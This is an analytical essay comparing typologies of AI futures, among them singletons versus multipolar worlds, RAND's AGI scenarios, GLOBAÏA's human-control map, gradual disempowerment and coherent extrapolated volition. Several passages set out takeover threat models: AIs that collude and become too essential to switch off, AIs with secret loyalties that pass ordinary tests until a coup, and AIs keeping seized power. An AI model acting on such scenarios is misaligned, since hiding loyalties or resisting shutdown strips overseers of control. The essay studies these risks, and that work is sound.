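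Even in complexity theory, mathematics doesn't determine every outcome. Impagliazzo notes that people in Cryptomania could build many kinds of electronic money, some of which protect users' anonymity better than others, and that choosing a standard would be a political decision. Aaronson and Barak's worlds are more relevant to voters but much less exact, because they make the sort of division Impagliazzo doesn't, such as splitting Cryptomania into a free world and an oppressive one.

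One reader, lewikee, claimed that without a lot of work on alignment, self-improving AI would nearly always lead to Paperclipalypse, because far more sets of values conflict with ours than match them. Aaronson replied that this treats a superintelligence as a random draw from all possible ones. He noted that in complexity theory, a random function has many properties that are rare among the functions computer scientists care about, and the AIs people build may be just as untypical of all possible AIs. His reply shows that counting possible values is a poor way to estimate the danger, though it doesn't show that the AIs people build will be friendly.

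The reader Nick Drozd suggested pairing each of Impagliazzo's five worlds with each of the five AI worlds, which gives 25 combinations, and asked whether any could be ruled out. One candidate is Algorithmica with AI-Fizzle. Impagliazzo argues that in Algorithmica a computer could learn any task that humans can do by finding the simplest program that reproduces an expert's answers. If the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, it would be very hard for AI to fizzle there, except by political decision. The other four complexity worlds wouldn't imply a fizzle, since humans are intelligent without a fast way of solving every NP problem.

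Barak's 2025 essay uses the analogy in a more promising way. In cryptography, the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key, so about 20 extra bits make a code a million times harder to break. If the work grew only with the square of the defender's effort, the same gain would take a thousand times the effort. Nobody knows how the reliability of an AI's obedience depends on the computing power used to improve it. Worlds defined by whether reliability improves exponentially, slowly or not at all would be much closer to Impagliazzo's, though they would not specify who gives the AI its orders.

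## One dominant power or many

Bostrom sorts outcomes by whether one power remains at the top (a singleton) or several do (a multipolar outcome). Neither Tegmark nor Aaronson and Barak sort their worlds this way.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom requires a singleton to be able to fend off every threat and to have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

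A treaty body could run a singleton if it had enough inspectors and soldiers to enforce its rules on every country. Bostrom also counts some worlds with no central body as singletons. Every advanced culture might come to hold the same basic values, or a moral code might spread that tells people to favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow such a code and can check on one another, the rest have a selfish reason to join. A singleton can also contain many groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does.

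These arrangements have little in common except the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but nobody wants to go first. Bostrom expects such problems to persist without a singleton. Independent powers might ruin themselves with arms races, waste the resources of space in a rush to colonise it, or evolve under competition into something nobody would have chosen. One of them might pull ahead and plunder the rest.

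The drawback of a singleton is that a bad one ruins a whole civilisation. If a single country adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and its reformers can point to a better example abroad. A singleton has no neighbours to make any of this possible, and with good enough surveillance a bad one might last forever.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is suggestive, but the number of independent states has recently increased, with United Nations membership rising from 51 in 1945 to 193 now.

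### Three things to count

People often call a world "unipolar" or "multipolar" without specifying what they are counting. They could be counting AI systems, principals, or top-level decision-makers (powers that nobody else can overrule), and these numbers can differ widely.

| World | AI systems | Principals | Top-level decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state dominates the world with a million copies of an AI | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
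| The same state has a nuclear-armed rival that it can't overrule and that has no AI | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2 |
| A hundred countries have one AI each, under a world authority that can overrule them all | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| An AI that serves nobody overrules everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the last column shows whether the world is a singleton. Katja Grace (2014) argues in *Superintelligence 7*, her summary of a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that all the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without dominating anything, because different people might control different copies.

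AI systems are also hard to count. Genewein and colleagues describe a route to superintelligence in which no single machine is superintelligent. Many human-level AIs might form an automated company with aims that none of its members has, or trade in a market whose overall behaviour none of them understands. They might also be copies of one AI under central direction. Human organisations need layers of managers because a boss can't talk to everybody, but an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

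A million copies under such a chief executive would act almost like one agent, while a million AIs trading in a market might have nobody in charge. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kind of organisation would arise in which situation. They also don't know how much near-identical AIs would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from their members' different skills.

### From a lead to domination

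Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how a technological race could produce a singleton. One project gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to stop the others from catching up. According to Grace, Bostrom's historical examples include leads of a few months to a few years. A gap of that size matters more if AI improves quickly, if ideas spread slowly, or if governments don't seize the winner's gains.

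The holder of such an advantage might not use it, though Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would be more likely to use it than a human group would. A reader of Grace's summary illustrated this with a gamble that has a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction. The United States would probably have declined it in 1945, but an AI that cared only about the average result might accept it. Another reader doubted that a few atom bombs would have been decisive, because the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry.

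Grace's summary includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world and normally sells or leases its technology. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

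A larger budget reduces the productivity gain needed. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, notes that Microsoft expected to spend $80 billion in one fiscal year. A single project with that much money would need to become only 125 times as productive to reach the same scale. That is still a huge jump, and a company that made it would be an obvious target for confiscation by its own government.

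A project might also dominate with much less than half the world's resources. Another of Grace's readers gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards also brought diseases and gained many local allies. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. Coalitions helped the invaders in Mexico and Peru, whereas Christiano expects them to limit a leader's advantage.

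In a critique of Bostrom's book, Hanson doubted that one project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks intelligence is a large collection of separate skills and tools, so no single discovery would improve them all. But Bostrom bases his warning about a wasteful race into space on a model by Hanson, which predicts the race if no singleton forms. Anyone who accepts both Hanson's doubt and his model has reason to expect a multipolar outcome and to worry about it.

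### Why speed matters

If two projects each double their capability every *T* months and one is *L* months ahead, the leader has always completed *L*/*T* more doublings, so it is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the other.

| Doubling time | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times |

Suppose ten projects, each six months behind the leader, pool their efforts, and their capabilities simply add up. If capability doubles every four months, the ten together have about 3.5 times the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, they have about 16% of it. A coalition that could restrain the leader when progress is slow may therefore be unable to do so when progress is fast.

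The number of powers is thus related to the speed of progress, so the two variables in the public summary of the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development, are not independent. Many equal developers could still exist when progress is fast, but only if the gaps between them are very short or knowledge spreads very quickly.

Acceleration makes a lead even more valuable. If the leader's AIs become good enough at research to cut the doubling time of its capability from four months to one, and its rival reaches the same level six months later, the leader's capability grows 64-fold in those six months while the rival's grows only 2.8-fold. The leader's advantage therefore rises from 2.8 times to 64 times. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* makes the stronger claim that once AI has mostly automated AI research, the leader's advantage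 can only grow. In this example, the advantage stops growing when the rival makes the same jump, but it would keep growing if every improvement in AI shortened the doubling time again.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the common view that gradual progress rules out a single winner. Its proponents expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft spreading growth among many projects. Even if capability doubles only once a year, a three-year lead amounts to a factor of eight, which gives Kokotajlo's argument some support, though that advantage might not be decisive.

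The formula also leaves out copying. If the rival can double its capability every three months by imitating a leader that needs four, it closes a 2.8-fold gap in 18 months. No project can keep doubling forever, either. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast digital researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

Most importantly, power depends on more than AI capability. A country whose AI is 64 times less capable than its rival's can still destroy the rival's cities if it has nuclear weapons the rival can't disable. It might also attack early, while it still has a chance.

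Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. But Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years, so even a crushing military victory can leave the winner far from dominating the defeated country, let alone the whole world.

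### Should this division come first?

The best argument for starting with the number of top-level decision-makers is that it changes what people need to ask next. Suppose everyone agrees that AIs must leave a tenth of the world's farmland to humans. In a singleton, the rule holds for as long as the agency at the top wants it to, so people need to know the agency's aims and whether anyone can correct them. With many powers, somebody has to stop each from taking a little more land than its rivals, so people need to know who would police the rule and what would happen if a strong power broke it.

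*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives a reason to look beyond the number of powers. In its scenario, companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them do. They begin to trade mostly with one another, and machines replace their workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

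Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure drives all three versions. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler usually rejoins them, and it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. Similarly, fixing or shutting down one AI might achieve little if others would take over its role. Critch thinks the story's outcome is possible whether AI improves slowly or quickly.

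This disaster is partly ordinary misalignment, because the companies' AIs have aims that nobody fully understands. AIs that faithfully served their shareholders would presumably leave them air to breathe. But competition could also lead obedient AIs to do damage. Every board might tell its AI to stop waiting for approval because slower companies were losing business, even if all the boards would have preferred to slow down together.

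Critch's story supports Bostrom's claim that a world without a top authority can fail to restrain itself. It also shows that the exact number of powers may matter little, since ten companies under strong competitive pressure could end up the same way as a thousand.

Treaties are harder to classify. A treaty could let international inspectors shut down any data centre but give them no say over taxes or borders. The world would then have one top authority for AI and nearly 200 for most other things. This is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but it could prevent an AI arms race. I would therefore ask which matters a single authority can settle, instead of giving the whole world one label.

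Creating such an authority would be difficult. After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan would have put nuclear technology under an international body, but the Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the United Nations, refused. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine the race to AGI and finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation against AGI's spread.

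### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues apply this kind of division to AGI. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They looked for high-impact outcomes and did not claim that these were the most probable. One axis of their grid is whether several actors race closely to develop AGI or one leads. The other axis is the result, with four possibilities: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or is never finished.

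In four scenarios, several actors are in the race.

- In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all succeed. Defence keeps pace with attack, and America and its allies move ahead by restricting their rivals' access to chips and data.
- In Cold War 2, the United States and China build roughly equivalent AGI, arm themselves with it, and try to make other countries dependent on their systems.
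- In The Wild Frontier, AGI is so cheap that companies, criminals and political radicals have it too. States can't cope with all the disruption, and some systems malfunction dangerously.
- In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts development and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China both sign it and then evade it.

In the other four, Pavel and colleagues assume one dominant actor.

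- In The New '90s, the American government takes direct control of AI development because the technology favours attackers, and foreign developers fall more than a year behind.
- In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI suits dictatorships. China exports surveillance technology and gains influence, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States.
- In The AGI Coup, companies rush to release superhuman systems, which collude and become too essential to switch off.
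- In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that it will fall behind permanently and considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, which could start a war.

Pavel and colleagues call centralization "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. Their grid can't demonstrate this, because they designed it to include all four outcomes under both centralized and decentralized development. Even if an official knew that one actor led the race, they couldn't use the grid to work out who benefited.

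The stories depend at least as much on other assumptions as on whether one power dominates. America comes out ahead in both "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" and "The New '90s", and one of the main differences between them is whether AI favours attack or defence. "Cold War 2" differs from "The Wild Frontier" largely in how much AGI costs. "The AGI Coup" happens only if alignment fails.

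Centralization is still a useful axis for American officials because they can influence it, for example by restricting chip exports. Pavel and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. They acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent, since cheaper training would make it harder for one country to dominate.

The rows describe how AGI is developed, which may not match who holds power afterwards. Several companies compete in The AGI Coup, but the scenario is in the single-actor row, presumably because the AIs end up acting together. Sorting the scenarios by their top-level decision-makers groups them differently.

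| Who is at the top | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| One power, or nearly so | The AGI Coup, possibly The New '90s |
| Several states | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, Cold War 2, The Corked Bottle, Authoritarian Advantage, Mushroom Cloud Computing |
| States and many other groups | The Wild Frontier |

The columns of RAND's grid have similar problems. Cold War 2 ends in rough parity but counts as a gain for America's adversaries, because Pavel and colleagues measure changes in power from before AGI. They considered a separate result in which both sides gain equally, but merged it into the first two because such gains often favour one side. The Corked Bottle is meant to be a world where AGI development has stopped, but both great powers continue to fund it.

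Better evidence might help settle which factors matter most. Pavel and colleagues call the subject "highly undertheorized". A year later, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has still received comparatively little rigorous attention.

The New '90s is named after the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. That world was not a singleton, since Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons. A one-year lead in AI could create one, depending on how quickly AI capability doubles. On the simple model, the lead would make American AI twice as capable as its nearest rival if the doubling time were a year, and about 4,000 times as capable if it were a month. Pavel and colleagues don't specify a doubling time, so their scenario could describe either a strong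 country among others or the beginning of a world government.

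## Outcomes mapped by how much control humans keep

A singleton can be an elected world government or an unelected machine, so the number of powers at the top doesn't show whether humans are still in charge. *How It Could Go*, a 2026 interactive map by the non-profit GLOBAÏA, plots each future as a dot. A dot's horizontal position shows how much control humans keep, and its vertical position shows how well they fare. The map has 26 ways for humans and AI to coexist, and users can add eight routes to an AI takeover.

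### The four corners

Tegmark's scenarios supply an example for each corner. The placements below follow from his descriptions and aren't GLOBAÏA's.

| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans fare well** | Protector God | Egalitarian Utopia |
| **Humans fare badly** | Zookeeper | Enslaved God with cruel owners |

Giving wellbeing its own axis is good design because it separates the factual question of control from the judgement of good and bad. The lower right corner also shows that "human control" may mean a few humans controlling everyone else. Extinction is harder to place because nobody is left to fare well or badly. Putting it at the bottom of the map would group it with worlds full of misery, which some people consider worse than extinction.

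GLOBAÏA compiled the scenarios from thought experiments, academic papers and expert speculation, according to the method notes in *Faster Than Oversight*, its longer survey of AI that includes the map. The notes give no criteria for placing a scenario on the map, so a reader who thinks a dot is in the wrong place can't tell whether she disagrees with GLOBAÏA about what happens in the scenario or about what counts as control.

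In the same survey, GLOBAÏA defines control as the ability to override an AI whatever it wants, and distinguishes this from alignment. Parents, for example, usually want what is good for their child, but the child can't overrule them. By this definition, humans have no control over a perfectly kind AI that they can't stop. GLOBAÏA also borrows five properties of control from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, including the ability to change an AI's goals and to shut it down. The map combines all five into one axis.

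### Counting dots

GLOBAÏA remarks that "most scenarios involve surrendering control". This describes a chosen list of scenarios and is not evidence about what is likely to happen.

AIs rule or have replaced humans in six of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but that proportion depends on how he divided the outcomes and is not evidence about the future. If he had split Conquerors in two, according to whether the AIs are conscious, the count would be seven of thirteen, a majority. Listing Enslaved God once for each kind of government that might own it would instead have made these scenarios a minority.

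The eight takeover routes could have a larger effect, since humans lose control in all of them by definition. If GLOBAÏA's remark covers all 34 dots, a majority is 18, so only 10 of the 26 forms of coexistence would need to involve losing control. The routes also aren't end states, so two of them could lead to the same world, which would then count twice.

The literature that GLOBAÏA drew on may be skewed too. People who fear AI have more reason to write about it escaping control, and a robot uprising gives a novelist more to write about than a well-run government does. GLOBAÏA states that its scenarios are not forecasts and that it wants the public to take the risks of AI seriously. But readers may still assume that a cluster of dots means a high probability, just as they may assume that the four boxes of a matrix are equally likely, when one scenario might be more likely than the other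 33 combined.

GLOBAÏA adds that the bad scenarios are the ones people can't reverse. Whether people can reverse a scenario is separate from how well they live in it. Extinction is irreversible, but so is a pleasant life under a kind ruler whom nobody can remove, while people have overthrown some very bad governments.

### Four powers

Control over an AI includes at least four powers: setting its goals, making the daily decisions, vetoing particular actions, and reversing the whole arrangement later. Human institutions often give a person or body some of these powers without the others. Shareholders can replace a company's directors but don't run its factories, and a constitutional court can strike down a law but can't write one.

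Consider three arrangements:

- An AI answers questions and does nothing else.
- An AI administrator runs a country according to a programme that voters have approved. Nobody can block a single decision, but voters can dismiss the AI every four years.
- A benevolent AI that nobody can remove has made human welfare its goal. It leaves people to run their own affairs, steps in only to prevent disasters, and drops any plan that a majority rejects.

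The table gives one point for each power that people hold.

| | Goals | Daily decisions | Veto | Reversal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI that only answers** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Administrator voters can dismiss** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Benevolent AI nobody can remove** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The administrator and the benevolent AI get the same total, although people under each hold exactly the powers that people under the other lack. The administrator leads by three points to two if reversal counts double, and the benevolent AI leads by the same margin if the veto does. The order depends entirely on the weights, which a single axis does not show.

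There is a good argument for giving extra weight to whether humans can take back control. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that people first give up control partly and voluntarily, before the loss suddenly becomes permanent and coercive. Voters who could still dismiss the AI would have a chance to stop before that happened.

The benevolent AI's two points are also open to dispute. It honours the veto by choice and could stop at any time, so someone who thinks a power held by permission isn't really a power would cut its total to zero.

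An AI can also hold a veto. The Imagining the Digital Future Center published four scenarios for 2040. In the one their author considers healthiest, people can choose how they deal with AIs, and the AIs can refuse illegal or unethical orders. A refusal takes power from the person giving the order but may protect everyone else, so whether it reduces human control depends on which people you consider.

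The AI that only answers questions ranks first, but its score depends on how people use its advice. If the advice is so good that every minister asks for it and always obeys, an observer might reasonably say that the AI now makes the daily decisions, even though the ministers still sign the papers. Its total would then fall to three, and people under the benevolent AI would have one power that people advised by this one lack.

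### Keeping the vote and losing the influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something similar could happen to a whole civilisation. People would matter less and less to the institutions around them, even if no AI plotted against anyone or improved suddenly. This could fill the empty cells in Tegmark's grid, where humans lose control without superintelligence.

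The argument starts from two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and this need has been so constant that it is easy to overlook. If machines do these things better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people, and people will also find it harder to steer them, because a strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the workers.

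Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Somebody can buy a coffee because she earns wages, and because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages too. If AI does the work, money will by default stop flowing to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want. As in Critch's story, companies that automate their decisions will tend to take business from those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues plot a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so the early figures would look reassuring.

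In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, and an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. That limit no longer applies once AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves. Human culture might still flourish, in a position Kulveit and colleagues compare to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which reach more people with better tools than ever before but have little influence in the states around them.

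Governments, too, have had to keep people fairly content because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more. Taxes on AI companies would be similar income, and automated police would never refuse an order. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is.

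Repairing one of these systems can damage another. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy coffee again, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* summarizes the process as a series of locally rational steps that no coalition is strong enough to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) charts only a route to the absolute kind, from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive. It does not cover a world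 where people live comfortably but their votes have no effect.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, political movements and conflicts that slow or reverse a trend. Expectations also matter. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may revolt long before it does.

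This isn't quite fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and conclude that companies and governments can use the connections between these systems to do harm. They also discuss protest, but expect governments with advanced AI to predict and suppress it. The outcome might therefore depend on when people revolt, because a revolt is much more likely to succeed while the state still needs human soldiers, who can refuse to shoot.

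Norway is also a counterexample among oil states. It has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Strong institutions might likewise survive the arrival of AI. The comparison has limits, since Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals, ministries and army.

Another objection is that ordinary people would have AI too. An honest, capable assistant could explain to each voter what was happening and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because each can do exactly what it is told while people gradually lose control of society. This shows that good assistants don't guarantee a good result, but millions of well-advised voters would surely improve the odds.

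These objections make gradual disempowerment less likely without making it incoherent, so a typology still needs a place for it.

### A world without a fixed position

GLOBAÏA's axis doesn't specify how to measure control. Suppose people now receive everything an economy produces, 100 units a year, and a generation later they receive 200 units out of 5,000 and still cast every vote. Their control is then complete if measured by votes, 4% if measured by their share of output, and twice what it was if measured by what they can afford to do with their own lives.

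Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, and the proportion of popular content that AIs create. Each would be worth knowing, but there is no formula for weighing control over corporate decisions against control over elections. The situation also keeps changing, and at some point voters lose the ability to reverse the shift of control to AIs. They may not notice when this happens, because they would find out only by trying to reverse it.

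A mapmaker could draw this world as a horizontal bar instead of a dot, with one end marking humans' formal control and the other their actual influence. A long bar would mean that the constitution no longer describes who makes the decisions.

### Is losing control itself the catastrophe?

Kulveit and colleagues think a permanent loss of human influence would be a catastrophe even if nobody's standard of living fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards goals it chooses. They also argue that this loss could plausibly lead to extinction. A reader who cares only about people's welfare could accept the second argument and reject the first.

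People whose welfare depends on an AI ruler's kindness may value control as insurance, since they would need a way to remove the ruler if it turned out to be unkind. They would no longer have this reason if they somehow knew that the AI would stay benevolent forever. Anyone who would still refuse to live under it must value self-government for its own sake, just as most adults would refuse a guardian who managed their lives slightly better than they do.

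Most individuals, though, have almost no control over humanity's future today. A farmer in a poor dictatorship who can't vote and can't get medicine for her daughter would lose little under a benevolent AI and might gain a great deal. But her grandchildren would lose any chance of governing themselves, as would everyone else's. People who care about minds in general might go further and accept a world run by flourishing AIs, with or without humans in it.

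A good future outside human control would be harder to sustain with several rival AIs in charge than with one, because competition would pressure them to take the land and energy left to humans. Their concern for people would have to survive that pressure through many generations of AIs. Otherwise, humans would need other protection, such as work that AIs would still pay for or the property rules of Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia. Neither looks dependable if AIs keep improving.

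The dispute over value also affects estimates of risk. Suppose two forecasters both expect a 30% chance that humans stay in control and do well, a 40% chance that AIs take control and humans do well, and a 30% chance of extinction. If only one of them thinks losing control is itself a catastrophe, that forecaster will put the risk of catastrophe at 70%, while the other will put it at 30%.

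## Good outcomes divided by whom the AI serves

Even if humans stay in control, it matters which humans do. An AI can be aligned with any principal, but many of the schemes don't name one. Tegmark doesn't specify who owns the captive god, and Aaronson and Barak's gods are benevolent to people in general. Technical researchers have often avoided the question too. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) points out that they have tended to study how to align an AI with a single human operator.

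### Six ways to serve one person

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six ways an AI can serve even one person. Suppose a landlord wants to sell his building and tells his AI to get the tenants out by Friday.

| The AI aligns with his | What it might do |
|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Empty the building by Friday, perhaps by setting it on fire |
| **Expressed intentions** | Keep the building intact and press the tenants to leave |
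| **Revealed preferences** | Give them another month, because he has always given in when tenants asked |
| **Informed preferences** | Let them stay, because a full building will sell for more |
| **Interests** | Talk him out of selling, because he will need the rent when he is old |
| **Values** | Find the tenants other homes first, because he owes them that |

Several of these goals protect the tenants, but mostly because of facts about this particular landlord. A well-informed, rational and spiteful landlord would still want to evict them, so Gabriel thinks an AI that follows informed preferences may need further limits. An AI that served the tenants' preferences could also fail them, because people who have had little all their lives often learn to want little. If it gave them only what they asked for, it would keep them poor.

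*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences as evidence of what people value, not as the target of alignment. But values are hard to define, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition as too vague to put into practice. It proposes looking for the criteria people use in their choices, excluding those that are only means to something else.

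Gabriel describes an AI aligned with values as one that does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Such an AI still needs a principal, the individual or society whose definition it follows. For example, a landlord and his society may disagree about what he owes his tenants, in which case whether the tenants keep their homes depends on which of the two the AI serves.

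### From one person to everyone

Each of the seven principals below could have a perfectly aligned AI, and somebody could still be wronged.

| Principal | What the world is like | Who could be wronged |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | She gets whatever she asks for, without needing soldiers or officials | Anyone she dislikes or forgets |
| **A company** | It makes nearly everything and earns most of the world's income | Customers with no other supplier, and people without shares |
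| **A state** | The government carries out its policies without mistakes | Dissidents and foreigners |
| **An electorate** | Voters get the policies they choose | Minorities, children and foreigners |
| **All humanity** | The AI weighs the wishes of everyone alive | People with unusual wishes, and future generations |
| **Idealized human values** | The AI does what people would want if they were wiser | People who disagree with their wiser selves |
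| **All beings with interests** | Animals and any sentient machines count too | Humans, if the others outweigh them |

Companies and states can only give orders through people. An AI that serves "the company" therefore needs a way to decide what to do when the chief executive wants to hide something from the shareholders. Ordinary AI products raise a similar question. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences, goals and well-being or other people's too.

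An AI that serves a large principal can still be unfair to everyone else. The American people are about 4% of humanity, so an AI that served them faithfully could harm the other 96%. Serving everyone is harder to define. For example, three equally large groups might disagree about whether a superintelligence should first restore nature, extend human lives or explore space.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
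|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | Nature | Long lives | Space |
| **Group B** | Long lives | Space | Nature |
| **Group C** | Space | Nature | Long lives |

If two thirds of people preferred nature to long lives, two thirds preferred long lives to space, and two thirds preferred space to nature, an AI told to obey the majority would have no answer, because a majority would prefer something else to each option. Whoever set the order of the votes could decide the result. Gabriel cites this kind of problem, first described by Condorcet, as an obstacle to combining everyone's views.

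Gabriel also considers looking for principles that most people could accept for their own reasons. Human rights are one candidate, since many cultures support them, although people agree more about protection from violence than about a right to goods and services. In another method, based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", people choose rules for AI without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Gabriel thinks they might insist that AI do the most for those who have least. Under a strong version of that rule, the obedient superintelligence in the opening example isn't aligned unless it also benefits the poorest people in other countries.

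### Seizing power with an obedient AI

The smallest principals are dangerous partly because they may not stay within their own borders or companies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group could use AI to seize power. They describe three ways for plotters to do without soldiers and officials who might refuse to help:

- Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
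- Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people then use, perhaps in the army.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

In a coup by secret loyalty, the AI appears to serve the state but serves the plotter. Testing whether it follows ordinary orders wouldn't reveal this, because it could obey everyone until the day of the coup. A coup through exclusive access requires no such deception, because everyone may know whom the AI serves and still be unable to stop it.

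A reader of the post joked that if AIs took over a country on someone's instructions and handed the power back to that person, "Seems like alignment is working." The same reader expected such plots to make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust their AIs to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to check them. The AIs might therefore keep power instead of handing it to the person who ordered the coup.

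### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should serve an idealized version of all humanity. In his opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision, whereas his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

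The AI would extend this reasoning to harder questions. For each person, it would predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had developed further alongside other people. It would then look for wishes that these predictions share. Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI cautious. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard that volition would be to explain to the person today.

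A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the result isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand today, that may justify protecting cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If humanity's volition proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop visibly and safely.

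Yudkowsky called this an "initial dynamic", meaning a first step rather than a permanent government. It would determine what people want next, which might be a constitution, a legislature or a different AI. He argued that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but accepted that their starting definition would have a large effect.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, calls it far too difficult for a first superintelligence and says a more limited AI should first remove the immediate danger. A small group would then control the most powerful machine on Earth and would have to keep its promise to hand the future to everyone.

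The group might have a respectable reason to break that promise. Arbital describes a scenario in which 90% of people, however wise they became, would want to own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests having the AI predict whether the project's contributors would, on reflection, approve the plan for everyone. If they would reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if they had the power. This would protect the artificial people, but it would also give the contributors a veto over what eight billion people want.

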